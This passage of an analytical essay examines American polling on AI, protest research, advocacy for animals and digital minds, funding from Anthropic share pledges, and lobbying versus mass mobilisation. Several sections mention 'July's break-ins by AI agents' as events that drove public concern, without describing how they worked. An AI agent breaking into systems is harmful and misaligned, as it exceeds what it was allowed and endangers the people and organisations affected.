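Earlier polls this year gave similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), conducted in February, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "at about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so it probably did not offer "not sure", and some undecided people may have chosen "about right". In early May, 71% said "too fast" in a YouGov poll (2026). Because the questions differed, these figures do not show a trend, but there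 is no sign that July's break-ins by AI agents produced a lasting jump.

Republicans may have become less likely to think AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said it was. By October, AP-NORC found that about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought so. The polls asked different questions, which may explain the drop, but Republicans may also be following Donald Trump, who cites China as a reason not to slow down. If they are, that is a problem for pause groups, which need support from both parties.

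Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These answers are more consistent with support for an international treaty than for a pause by one country.

Support rises when the question makes caution sound easy. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 chose a careful approach that manages risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But almost any policy could count as careful, including several that PauseAI would consider useless.

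Support can also fall quickly when a policy has drawbacks. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area, falling to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bills and 12% if it added $50. That drop is bad for AI companies, but support for a pause could also fall if people thought it would delay a cancer treatment, especially since many CBS survey respondents hoped for medical breakthroughs.

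People have also formed these opinions without knowing much about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an online survey of 5,154 adults in July, in which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Opinions based on so little knowledge may change once AI companies spend heavily to campaign against a particular law.

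### Whether animals count

Most Americans think animals deserve protection, and they give animals much higher priority than machines. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 adults, along with 582 AI researchers. Support for protecting the welfare of animals and the environment was much higher than support for protecting AI systems that have experiences, which was closer to support for protecting businesses.

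This sympathy for animals has little effect on what most people eat. In late 2024, 90% of the representative sample in Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) ate meat without special restrictions, and only 3% were vegetarian or vegan. People who eat chicken may still want a law that gives chickens more room, but these figures suggest that animal groups should ask voters about a specific law and how much it would raise food prices, not only whether animals matter.

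It is also unclear how many people connect animals with AI. The priorities reported from the AP-NORC poll include jobs, the environment, economic growth and competition with China, but not animals. Sentience Institute is well placed to find out, because it has surveyed Americans about animals and food since 2017 and about AI since 2021. It could ask, for instance, whether a company that sells AI to chicken farms should have to consider the chickens' welfare.

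### Whether AI could be sentient

AIMS has covered sentient AI for longer than most surveys. Its first three rounds, one in 2021 and two in 2023, had 3,500 participants in total (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024). Concern for AI systems was already higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that it had risen significantly by 2023.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI has also grown, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. With about a thousand people per round, each four-point rise could be partly chance, but the total rise of eight points almost certainly is not. These percentages exclude anyone who answered "no opinion".

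Most supporters of a ban seem to have future systems in mind. In the 2024 round, only 17% thought sentient AI already existed, while 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median estimate was a 5% chance that some AI system already had experiences, a 30% chance that one would by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. The AI researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%.

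The level of support for a ban depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how they put the question.

| Survey | Proposal | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, late 2024, representative sample | Ban the development of sentient AI | 66% |
| AIMS, late 2024, sample from Prolific | Ban the development of sentient AI | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience | 41% |
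| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Governments should ban it | 31% |

Prolific is a website where people take part in studies for pay. Its users were more liberal and far more familiar with AI than the representative sample, and 64% of them had talked with an AI system, compared with 29% of the representative sample. They were also less worried about AI and less concerned for it. Many researchers test messages on Prolific because it is quick, but a message that works there may not work on voters.

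Part of the gap between the two surveys arises because Dreksler and colleagues included people who were neutral or didn't know in their percentages. Among those who took a side, 57% wanted developers never to build such systems and 43% wanted a government ban. Dreksler and colleagues also asked about "subjective experience", which is broader than sentience and may sound less alarming. A campaigner who quotes only the 66% is therefore probably overstating how firmly the public wants a ban.

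Dreksler and colleagues asked people to imagine an AI system that they were confident had experiences. More agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect, legal protection and care like that given to pets. Support for letting it vote or become a citizen was much lower. People were divided on whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake.

The public also wanted stronger evidence than the precautionary argument requires. Half said they would need to be at least 67% confident that a system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. Long and colleagues think even a 2% chance that AI systems will soon be moral patients is too high to ignore. Eleos and similar groups may therefore find it easier to win public support for modest steps, such as testing systems before release, than to persuade people that a small chance of sentience creates a duty.

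### Why concern could lead to protection or to a ban

People who worry that AI might suffer could support laws to protect it or a ban on creating sentient AI, but people who fear sentient AI could also support a ban without caring about the AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and only 14% disagreed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses AIMS data to study how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulation.

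The 2024 AIMS results are consistent with this. On scales where higher numbers mean more agreement, people averaged 4.82 for caution about sentient AI and 4.72 for feeling threatened by AI, but only 3.98 for treating sentient AI well and 3.81 for activism on its behalf. A campaign that made people think about sentient machines could therefore win more support for banning them than for protecting them, whatever its organisers intended.

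In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) describe four possible futures, depending on whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. They judge the worst to be the one in which AI is conscious but people deny it, followed by the one in which people wrongly believe it is conscious. They recommend that nobody deliberately build conscious AI and that researchers work to reduce the uncertainty.

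A ban on conscious AI would suit both fearful and compassionate voters, but it could go wrong in a way that matters only to the compassionate ones. Developers might create a conscious system by accident, and under a ban, a company that saw signs of consciousness in its product would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Fernandez and colleagues mention the worry that developers may suppress evidence to escape regulation. A ban without compulsory outside testing could therefore bring about the future they consider worst. Advocates for digital minds who support a ban should also ask for the tests.

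Legislators have shown more interest in banning AI personhood. Caviola and colleagues report that Ohio, South Carolina and Washington all introduced bills to do this. Such a law would limit the status of sentient AI without stopping anyone from creating it, so it offers nothing to people who want to prevent the suffering of digital minds.

Users' attachment to chatbots could push policy in another direction. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users protested online under the slogan #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their posts. Demands based on rights were noticeably more common in posts that complained strongly about being denied a choice. Protests based on a relationship with the model showed no such pattern. This suggests the users' anger at the company helped turn private disappointment into a public campaign. Such a campaign might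 lead to a law requiring companies to keep old models available, but the law would mainly protect customers.

### From agreeing to acting

People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may not consider it when they vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters give an issue such low priority, officials and industry largely decide what happens.

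They then tested which warnings might change this. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

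The method forces people to choose between messages, so it measures only which ones they prefer. It doesn't measure whether a message, whatever its rank, would move people to act. Focus groups gave a reason to doubt the message about jobs. People cared a great deal about their work, but often thought it was up to them to retrain and saw no reason to contact a politician.

Campaigners may not have to choose one theme. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to July's break-ins, and only after that to future catastrophes. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" follows roughly this order.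 However, focus groups are small, and their participants are reacting to messages rather than deciding whether to attend a protest.

Message tests may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in two experiments with 14,779 participants. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. If the same is true of leaflets and speeches, a campaign that chooses the message people find most convincing may not be choosing the one most likely to make them act.

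PauseAI could do better with the tools it already has by randomly sending supporters different versions of an appeal and counting how many write to a politician. An animal group could do the same and has more reason to, because none of the six themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested was about animals or digital minds.

### What large protests do to votes

Protests usually take place where people already support the cause, so a researcher who finds more votes for it there can't tell whether the protest produced them. Several studies address this by comparing counties where it rained on the day of a protest with counties where it didn't. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains in a particular county on a particular day is close to random. If the cause later does better in counties that stayed unexpectedly dry, the protest probably helped.

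Michael Dickens reviewed these studies in *Do protests work?*. He had donated to PauseAI US and said he would prefer to find that protests work.

| Protests | Estimated effect of better weather | Dickens's rating of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable attitudes to the environment up 0.9 points, and 1.67 points among people under 20 | High |
| Tea Party (conservative, against taxes), 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 points | High |
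| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.48 points, turnout up 0.41 points | Medium |
| Violent civil rights-era protests, 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters down 5.56 points | Medium |

The Tea Party study holds up well. In *Do political protests matter*, Madestam and colleagues repeated the calculation with rainfall on many dates between 1980 and 2008 when there was no rally. None of those dates produced as large a cumulative effect as the day of the protests. The Earth Day result for the whole population is small enough to be chance, but the result for young people probably is not. Rain on the first Earth Day, but not on other days, also predicted more birth defects about ten years later, presumably because weaker demonstrations led to weaker limits on pollution.

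Dickens left a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests out of his totals. The study seemed to show a gain of 2.7 points, but rain in most of the periods used as a check also "predicted" the vote, including a two-week period a month before the protests began. Leaving it out was to his credit, since it supported the conclusion he hoped for.

Combining the studies of the three peaceful protests in the table, Dickens estimated a gain of about 1.6 points, enough to decide a close election. When he assumed that for each study there was another, unpublished one that found no effect, the estimate fell to 0.8 points and was barely statistically significant. He still thinks there is a 90% chance that protests work in certain contexts.

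The effect does not seem limited to the United States. Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*, used rainfall to study French demonstrations against the presidential candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002. Larger protests reduced votes for Le Pen and abstentions, and increased votes for Jacques Chirac, partly by making it less respectable to vote for Le Pen.

In each of these elections, voters who sympathised with the protesters had someone to vote for or against. The Tea Party protests raised the Republican vote without lowering the Democratic one, which suggests they mainly brought out people who already agreed. A march for an AI pause could also bring out people who agree, but AP-NORC found that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so those voters would not know which candidate to choose. To expect a similar effect, PauseAI would first need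 candidates who support a pause, and an animal group would need candidates who promise something for animals.

The protests in these studies were also very large and nationwide. The AI marches of 2026 drew at most about a thousand people each, mostly in a few cities. Winning votes also doesn't guarantee a law. Social Change Lab, a research group whose work Dickens was checking, rated the evidence that protests change policy as low and mixed, and there was little evidence that they change policymakers' beliefs.

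### Disruptive protest and the radical flank

Stop AI's members block doors because they think polite marches are too easy to ignore. Research on climate protest gives them some support. Clara Vandeweerdt and a colleague chose 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests in Britain and showed them to a fairly representative group of adults. More widely read articles were more likely to be chosen, so the experiment resembles what the public sees. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results that were mostly good for environmental attitudes.

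Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study which found that extreme actions risk turning people against the groups that carry them out, but may increase concern about climate change. A group that cares only about its cause might accept that tradeoff, but it is riskier for a group that also needs members, donors and meetings with politicians.

Extreme groups can also change how people see moderate ones, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if Stop AI makes PauseAI look more reasonable, and negative if people come to distrust both. Experiments have found some support for the positive version, but it's unclear how well they reflect real campaigns. Other research suggests that extreme actions can make people identify less with a whole movement, or lead governments to restrict it.

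The effect can be positive only if the public knows that the moderate group exists and differs from the radical one. Many people have heard of several environmental organisations, but few could explain how the similarly named Stop AI and PauseAI differ. The climate results may therefore overstate the benefit to AI groups, at least until PauseAI is better known.

Violence is much more dangerous for these organisations. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Violent protests in the 1960s seem to have lost the Democrats white votes. That evidence concerns riots rather than a threat by one person, but it supports PauseAI's policy of disowning violent activists at once.

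Campaigns for digital minds have a radical flank too. UFAIR, with its chatbot leaders, could make Eleos's requests for welfare tests seem modest, or it could convince journalists that the whole subject is silly. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is more likely. Researchers could show one group of people an article about UFAIR and another an unrelated article, then ask both whether AI companies should test for signs of sentience.

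### What protests about AI have achieved

The rainfall method will not work for AI protests until sizeable ones take place in hundreds of places on the same day. For now the evidence consists of individual cases, several of which appear in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles against designing AI for weapons. In October 2024, after intense local pressure, the Board of Aldermen in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which effectively ended a planned project.

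Other protests in the same collection made larger demands and achieved less. The 2023 open letter started a global debate but did not bring about the six-month halt it asked for. The activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike against Anthropic over the race to AGI, and Anthropic has continued to release more capable models.

The two successful campaigns each opposed a single contract or building, and the decision-makers depended on the people who objected. Google needed its engineers, and the aldermen needed local votes. Anthropic doesn't depend on hunger strikers in this way. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, however.

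*Go mobilize* compares AI protests with the campaigns against genetically modified food and finds that AI protesters' main weakness is a lack of political allies. It argues that this outweighs the reasons for optimism in the short run. ControlAI's work with British lawmakers has since reduced this weakness in Britain. It recruited those lawmakers mostly through briefings rather than marches, but future marchers could support them.

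Animal advocates could learn more from Peculiar than from the national marches. People who live near a proposed AI-run chicken farm may object to the smell, the lorries and the loss of jobs, and they vote in local elections. Advocates could join them and ask the council to refuse permission. But if the council refused, the farm might just be built in another town, so advocates would also need rules that apply everywhere.

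Digital minds have no neighbours of this kind. Their nearest equivalent is the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, who care strongly about a particular model and say so in public. But those users want to keep talking to it, and nobody knows whether that would be good for the model.

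## Who pays, and how money shapes strategy

The organisations that run courses, marches and welfare tests have little money. Ronen Bar could find no official budget figures for groups working on AI and non-humans, so he estimated their budgets from conversations with people in the field, leaving out academic research. Two grants give a sense of what larger donors can afford. One appears in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), and the other in *Support us*, the donor list of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

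| Recipient or spender | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups working on AI and non-humans | $4–5 million | 2024 | Bar's estimate |
| Major AI safety funds | Just over $100 million | 2024 | Total that Bar cites |
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 | 2023 to mid-2026 | PauseAI's own figure |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 | May 2026 | One grant |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 | One grant from Coefficient Giving |

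The AI safety funds spent at least twenty times as much as all the groups Bar counted. PauseAI averaged less than $200,000 a year, and the Epoch AI grant was more than 37 times what PauseAI had spent since it began. Research groups have costs that volunteers don't, so the difference doesn't show that PauseAI deserved the money more. But it is consistent with Gates's complaint in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups have had far too little compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and is hardly neutral, but the gap is too large for bias to explain.

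### Who funds animals and digital minds

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, coordinates the Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. According to Caviola and colleagues, the consortium issued the first large call for proposals on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. It offered fellowships for researchers and career changers, and money for projects in areas such as law, governance and public communication. A group that wanted to organise citizens would have had to present its work as public communication.

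The call had closed by January 2026, but Macroscopic Ventures, which lists AI welfare among its priorities, expected to expand its grants significantly. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also appeared open to funding work on digital minds if Coefficient Giving recommended it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these funders and has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. It has separate funds for AI safety and animal welfare, which outside donors can contribute to. A project on AI and animals could fit either fund, or the staff of each could decide that it belongs with the other.

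The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expected to give $34.92 million in its 2025 round (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). For 2026, it offered $10 million to $20 million in a main track that it describes in terms of humanity's survival. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists a new animal welfare round of $2 million to $4 million. That round could nearly equal the whole budget of the field Bar described, but AI projects presumably have to compete for it with more familiar work for animals.

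The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, says that more money has already reached the animal movement and that more may follow. It has asked charities to set ambitious goals and submit plans for growth. A charity that campaigns against cages can meet this request by planning campaigns in more countries. A group still working out what to ask AI companies for will find it harder, and may be tempted to promise another course or conference because those are easy to plan and count.

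### The money from Anthropic

Much of the new money may come from people who own shares in Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values these pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. In March, when investors valued the company much lower, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put them at $37.8 billion. Bar's groups had less than $5.6 million in 2024, which is one twenty-thousandth of the November figure.

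Charities can't spend any of this yet. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that the founders' pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's listing documents. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price also fell below the offer price within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

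There is some reason to expect animals to benefit. Takvim lists animal welfare among the causes prominent with Anthropic's staff, some of whom have invited charities to the company's offices to discuss their giving. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals' welfare, told the Associated Press he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He had met only a couple of Anthropic employees, and thought knowing the advisers who help donors plan their giving might matter more.

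The sentience-focused groups already meet people from AI companies at their own events. In February 2026, advocates and AI researchers met at a summit at Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco. MIT Technology Review reported on the summit on 23 March, and AInauten's *The Bay Area's animal welfare movement wants to recruit AI* summarises that article. But these groups will have many competitors for donations. Peter Singer described the new wealth as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. A donor who cares about animals may also prefer a charity with a long record to one that began in 2024.

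Shorb says effective altruists have learned not to depend on one funder. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed and charities lost grants they had counted on. Gifts of Anthropic shares are safer in one respect, because the donors acquired the shares honestly and nobody should be able to demand the money back. But having fifty donors at Anthropic protects a charity less than it seems to, because one bad year for the company could make all fifty poorer.

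### What American law allows a charity to do

American tax law gives charities a financial reason to prefer some tactics to others. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation, the usual legal form for a charity, but such an organisation may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. Under an optional formula, known as the "h" election, it can spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, and lower percentages above that. It can spend only a quarter of this allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

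A charity that spends $600,000 a year could therefore spend $115,000 on lobbying, including at most $28,750 on appeals to the public. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count towards the limit, so it restricts a volunteer movement less than one that pays organisers and buys advertisements.

Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. A charity can spend as much as it likes on talking to AI companies, commenting on a regulator's rules, training specialists or explaining the risks of AI without taking a side on a bill. Most of the sentience-focused groups' work is of this kind. Their preference for specialists probably has other causes, but an American group that moved from welfare tests to campaigning for an animal welfare law would face a limit on how much it could spend.

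A group can avoid the limits on lobbying by setting up a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can lobby freely but whose donors usually get no tax deduction. PauseAI US chose both forms. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, its founder described setting up a charity under the "h" election and a separate Action Fund, which could take more than a year and a half. Until then, PauseAI US had to use the charitable status of another organisation, Manifund, to apply to foundations. It received its own status in December 2024 (Elmore, 2024, *AMA PauseAI US needs money*).

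The international PauseAI organisation is a Dutch foundation with Dutch charitable status, according to its website. The American limits don't apply to it directly, but Americans can't normally deduct gifts to it, which is a disadvantage because so many potential large donors live in California.

### When donors own AI shares

Holly Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving is connected to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who was an early investor. He and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But if that non-profit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

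None of this shows that the shares explain the refusal. Many people in AI safety who hold no such shares doubt that protests work, and a funder who agreed with them would also have turned PauseAI US down. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that it increasingly works with donors beyond Good Ventures, but that does not answer Elmore's accusation. Whether it funds organisations that oppose Anthropic by other means would be better evidence. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and still published the accusation, which counts slightly in the funder's favour.

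In other cases, shareholders and others with ties to the AI industry do fund opposition to it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund made several early grants to PauseAI US. The fund then gave the group nothing in its main grant round, which Elmore had not expected, and the group had to appeal for donations. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs Pull the Plug, whose members disrupt AI companies' events. It also reports that tech insiders fund several similar campaigns.

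Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about superintelligence, still owns shares in OpenAI. According to AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he has promised all the proceeds to AI safety organisations and thinks only political action will slow the companies down. If campaigners won a pause before he could sell, the shares, and therefore his donation, would probably lose much of their value. A pause group that accepts such pledges should ask donors to sell as early as they can, and should not plan its budget around a high share price.

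The less dramatic danger for sentience-focused groups is that they could come to depend on donors who work for the companies they assess. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to non-profits that might do the reviewing. If a group that assesses Claude's welfare received half its budget from Anthropic's staff, its director would know, without being threatened, which findings might upset the people who pay the salaries.

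Employees may also sincerely prefer work that leaves their company free to keep developing AI. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risks in ways that don't slow them down. Welfare tests and kinder training data fit that description, but a ban on creating sentient AI does not. If staff donations became the main source of funding, groups concerned with digital minds might do more testing and say less about a ban, even with everyone acting in good faith. There is no clear evidence that this has happened. A group could make such a shift easier to detect by publishing the share of its income that comes from AI companies' employees.

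Full disclosure is difficult when donors want to stay anonymous. PauseAI UK says that much of the money now available to it is offered on condition of anonymity, and that some donors fear retaliation from the AI companies that employ them. It asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 where the money came from and whether they have major financial interests in AI, and its board then decides whether to accept the gift. Donors with a large stake in one AI company may not attach conditions, and PauseAI UK will return a gift if the donor tries to influence its strategy. It applies similar rules to advisers who recommend donations.

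These are sensible rules for undisclosed donors, but outsiders can't check whether the board follows them. All four board members are long-standing PauseAI members, and one is the director, who needs the money to hire staff. Adding one independent person with access to the donor list would take little effort.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build AGI, so none of them can threaten to withdraw support. It says donors do not influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who has sat on its board from the start. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, so the policy does not remove every financial link to these companies.

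### PauseAI's three budgets

In June 2026 PauseAI announced that its money would run out in October. It described what it would do with three different annual budgets.

| Annual budget | PauseAI's plan |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | Keep the executive team and hold two training conferences a year at their present size |
| About $1 million | Hire directors of operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers; give chapters meaningful funding and develop new ones in Asia |
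| About $3.5 million | Have five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and a content team; run its first paid campaigns; give chapters roughly ten times as much |

Even the smallest budget, which PauseAI called "survival", was at least one and a half times its average spending until then. An older plan shows how this came about. PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank at the time, and nearly everyone was a volunteer, so it expected to hire an organiser and keep holding protests without new funding. A further €200,000 would have paid for a social media director, a video maker and more advertising. By 2026 it had a paid executive team, which made it better organised but also meant it had salaries to pay every month. Its first new hires would now be organisers and managers.

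Maxime Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. This is hard to judge from PauseAI's record, because the group achieved a good deal on little money by relying on capable volunteers, and ten times the money will not produce ten times as many of them. Money could more plausibly help groups that have more applicants than they can absorb, since part of their problem is a shortage of paid organisers.

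The shortage had already affected the chapters. *One year of PauseAI UK* warned that the global organisation could support the British chapter only until the end of June. In an appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK said its reserves would cover about three months of minimal spending.

PauseAI did not close in October. Fournes was still giving interviews as its head in November, including one in Sabah, *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı*. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that the French chapter was organising the Paris march. The march is weak evidence about the global organisation's finances, because the French chapter has its own paying members and payroll. It is unclear who filled the funding gap or how long the money will last.

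PauseAI did gain many more potential small donors in the autumn. In the week of Coxon's resignation, 681 people signed up to volunteer, compared with about 100 a week after the July break-ins. If each of them gave $10 a month, they would provide about $82,000 a year, more than a quarter of the survival budget. 2,500 such members would cover all of it, without PauseAI having to rely on donors who own shares in AI companies.

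## Choosing between public mobilisation and expert lobbying

A small group with enough money for one more salary can hire an organiser to find and train volunteers, or a lobbyist to talk to politicians and the heads of AI companies. Supporters of both choices accept that these leaders make the final decisions, but they disagree about what keeps the leaders from making better ones.

### Why a convinced politician may do nothing

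PauseAI's leaders argue for organisers by imagining a member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing from ControlAI and believes most of it.

1. If she acts, she has to pick a fight with an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and get ahead of colleagues who would rather wait.
2. If she does nothing, she loses nothing, because no voters have written to her about AI.
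3. A better briefing would change neither of these facts.
4. Therefore somebody has to change her incentives, and a large number of voters who will remember the issue at the next election can do that.

Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI in Brussels but asked for more public support, is close to a real example. Her request is weak evidence on its own, since a politician who would rather not act can politely blame a lack of public interest. But an Australian volunteer had a similar experience at a first meeting with a politician's office, where a staff member claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI.

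Colleagues, as well as voters, can change a politician's incentives. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, who once worked in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does but go out of business if they lose it alone. Politicians can likewise warn about AI more safely when their colleagues do too. ControlAI's list of more than 110 British supporters shows nervous lawmakers that they would not be alone, without requiring any marches.

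Politicians' fear of blame may also help lobbyists. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster if they were warned and did nothing. A briefing is such a warning, so it makes inaction riskier for the politician who receives it. But this works only if voters would care enough to punish that politician, so lobbyists who rely on it also rely on the public.

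Lawmakers' behaviour in autumn 2026 gives PauseAI's argument some support. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, on a meeting he had arranged in Washington with one representative. About six members of Congress came through, asking basic questions such as how much time was left. Lawmakers were reacting to rising attention even though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

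That attention came mainly from July's break-ins by AI agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic rather than from volunteers' campaigns. Expert persuasion also mattered. Representative Greg Casar was more willing than most to respond because Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already convinced him of the danger.

### Why persuading a few people may be enough

Lobbyists also gained a good example that September, when four people changed the stated policy of much of the AI industry without an election or a new law. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that on the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier". He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals did not. Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, and postponed its stock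 market listing until 2027, citing safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also agreed.

Someone who helped persuade Amodei in private might have achieved more than all the San Francisco marches. But Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's posts started a public argument. By then, politicians from both parties had responded to the posts, and Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, had backed a pause (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much the company heads acted from conviction and how much they wanted to pre-empt public anger.

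Outsiders also can't easily enforce such promises. Some employees have formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold their bosses to these promises, and another organiser is trying to start a union focused on safety. These employees are few, but their companies depend on them, so they may be able to apply pressure that voters and lobbyists can't.

Advocates for animals and digital minds have a further reason to prefer lobbying. Ronen Bar thinks many people who work on AI care much more about all sentient beings than the average person does. His impression comes largely from conversations, and people who agree to talk to an animal advocate are probably more sympathetic than their colleagues. Even so, a lobbyist needs only a few sympathetic people in the right jobs, while a mass campaign has to win over people with no particular interest in the subject.

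Governments can also act without a movement behind them. One critic of PauseAI's argument pointed to the American government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model, and suggested that whoever was in contact with the White House had far more leverage than a public campaign. PauseAI's leaders conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that people at the top are hard to influence, that companies already spend heavily on trying, and that another president can reverse an overnight decision just as quickly. This is a good reply if a policy has to last for decades, but it matters less to someone who expects superintelligence within three years and mainly wants to get through that period.

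Supporters of lobbying also hope that private conversations will keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Whether this works depends on how much money lobbyists spend and how visibly. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that a handful of AI safety organisations in Washington rely on similar tactics. He warns that if newly rich AI employees pour money into them, the money will provoke opponents and raise suspicion. Conspicuous spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. A private briefing carries much less of this risk than a large political fund, although both count as lobbying.

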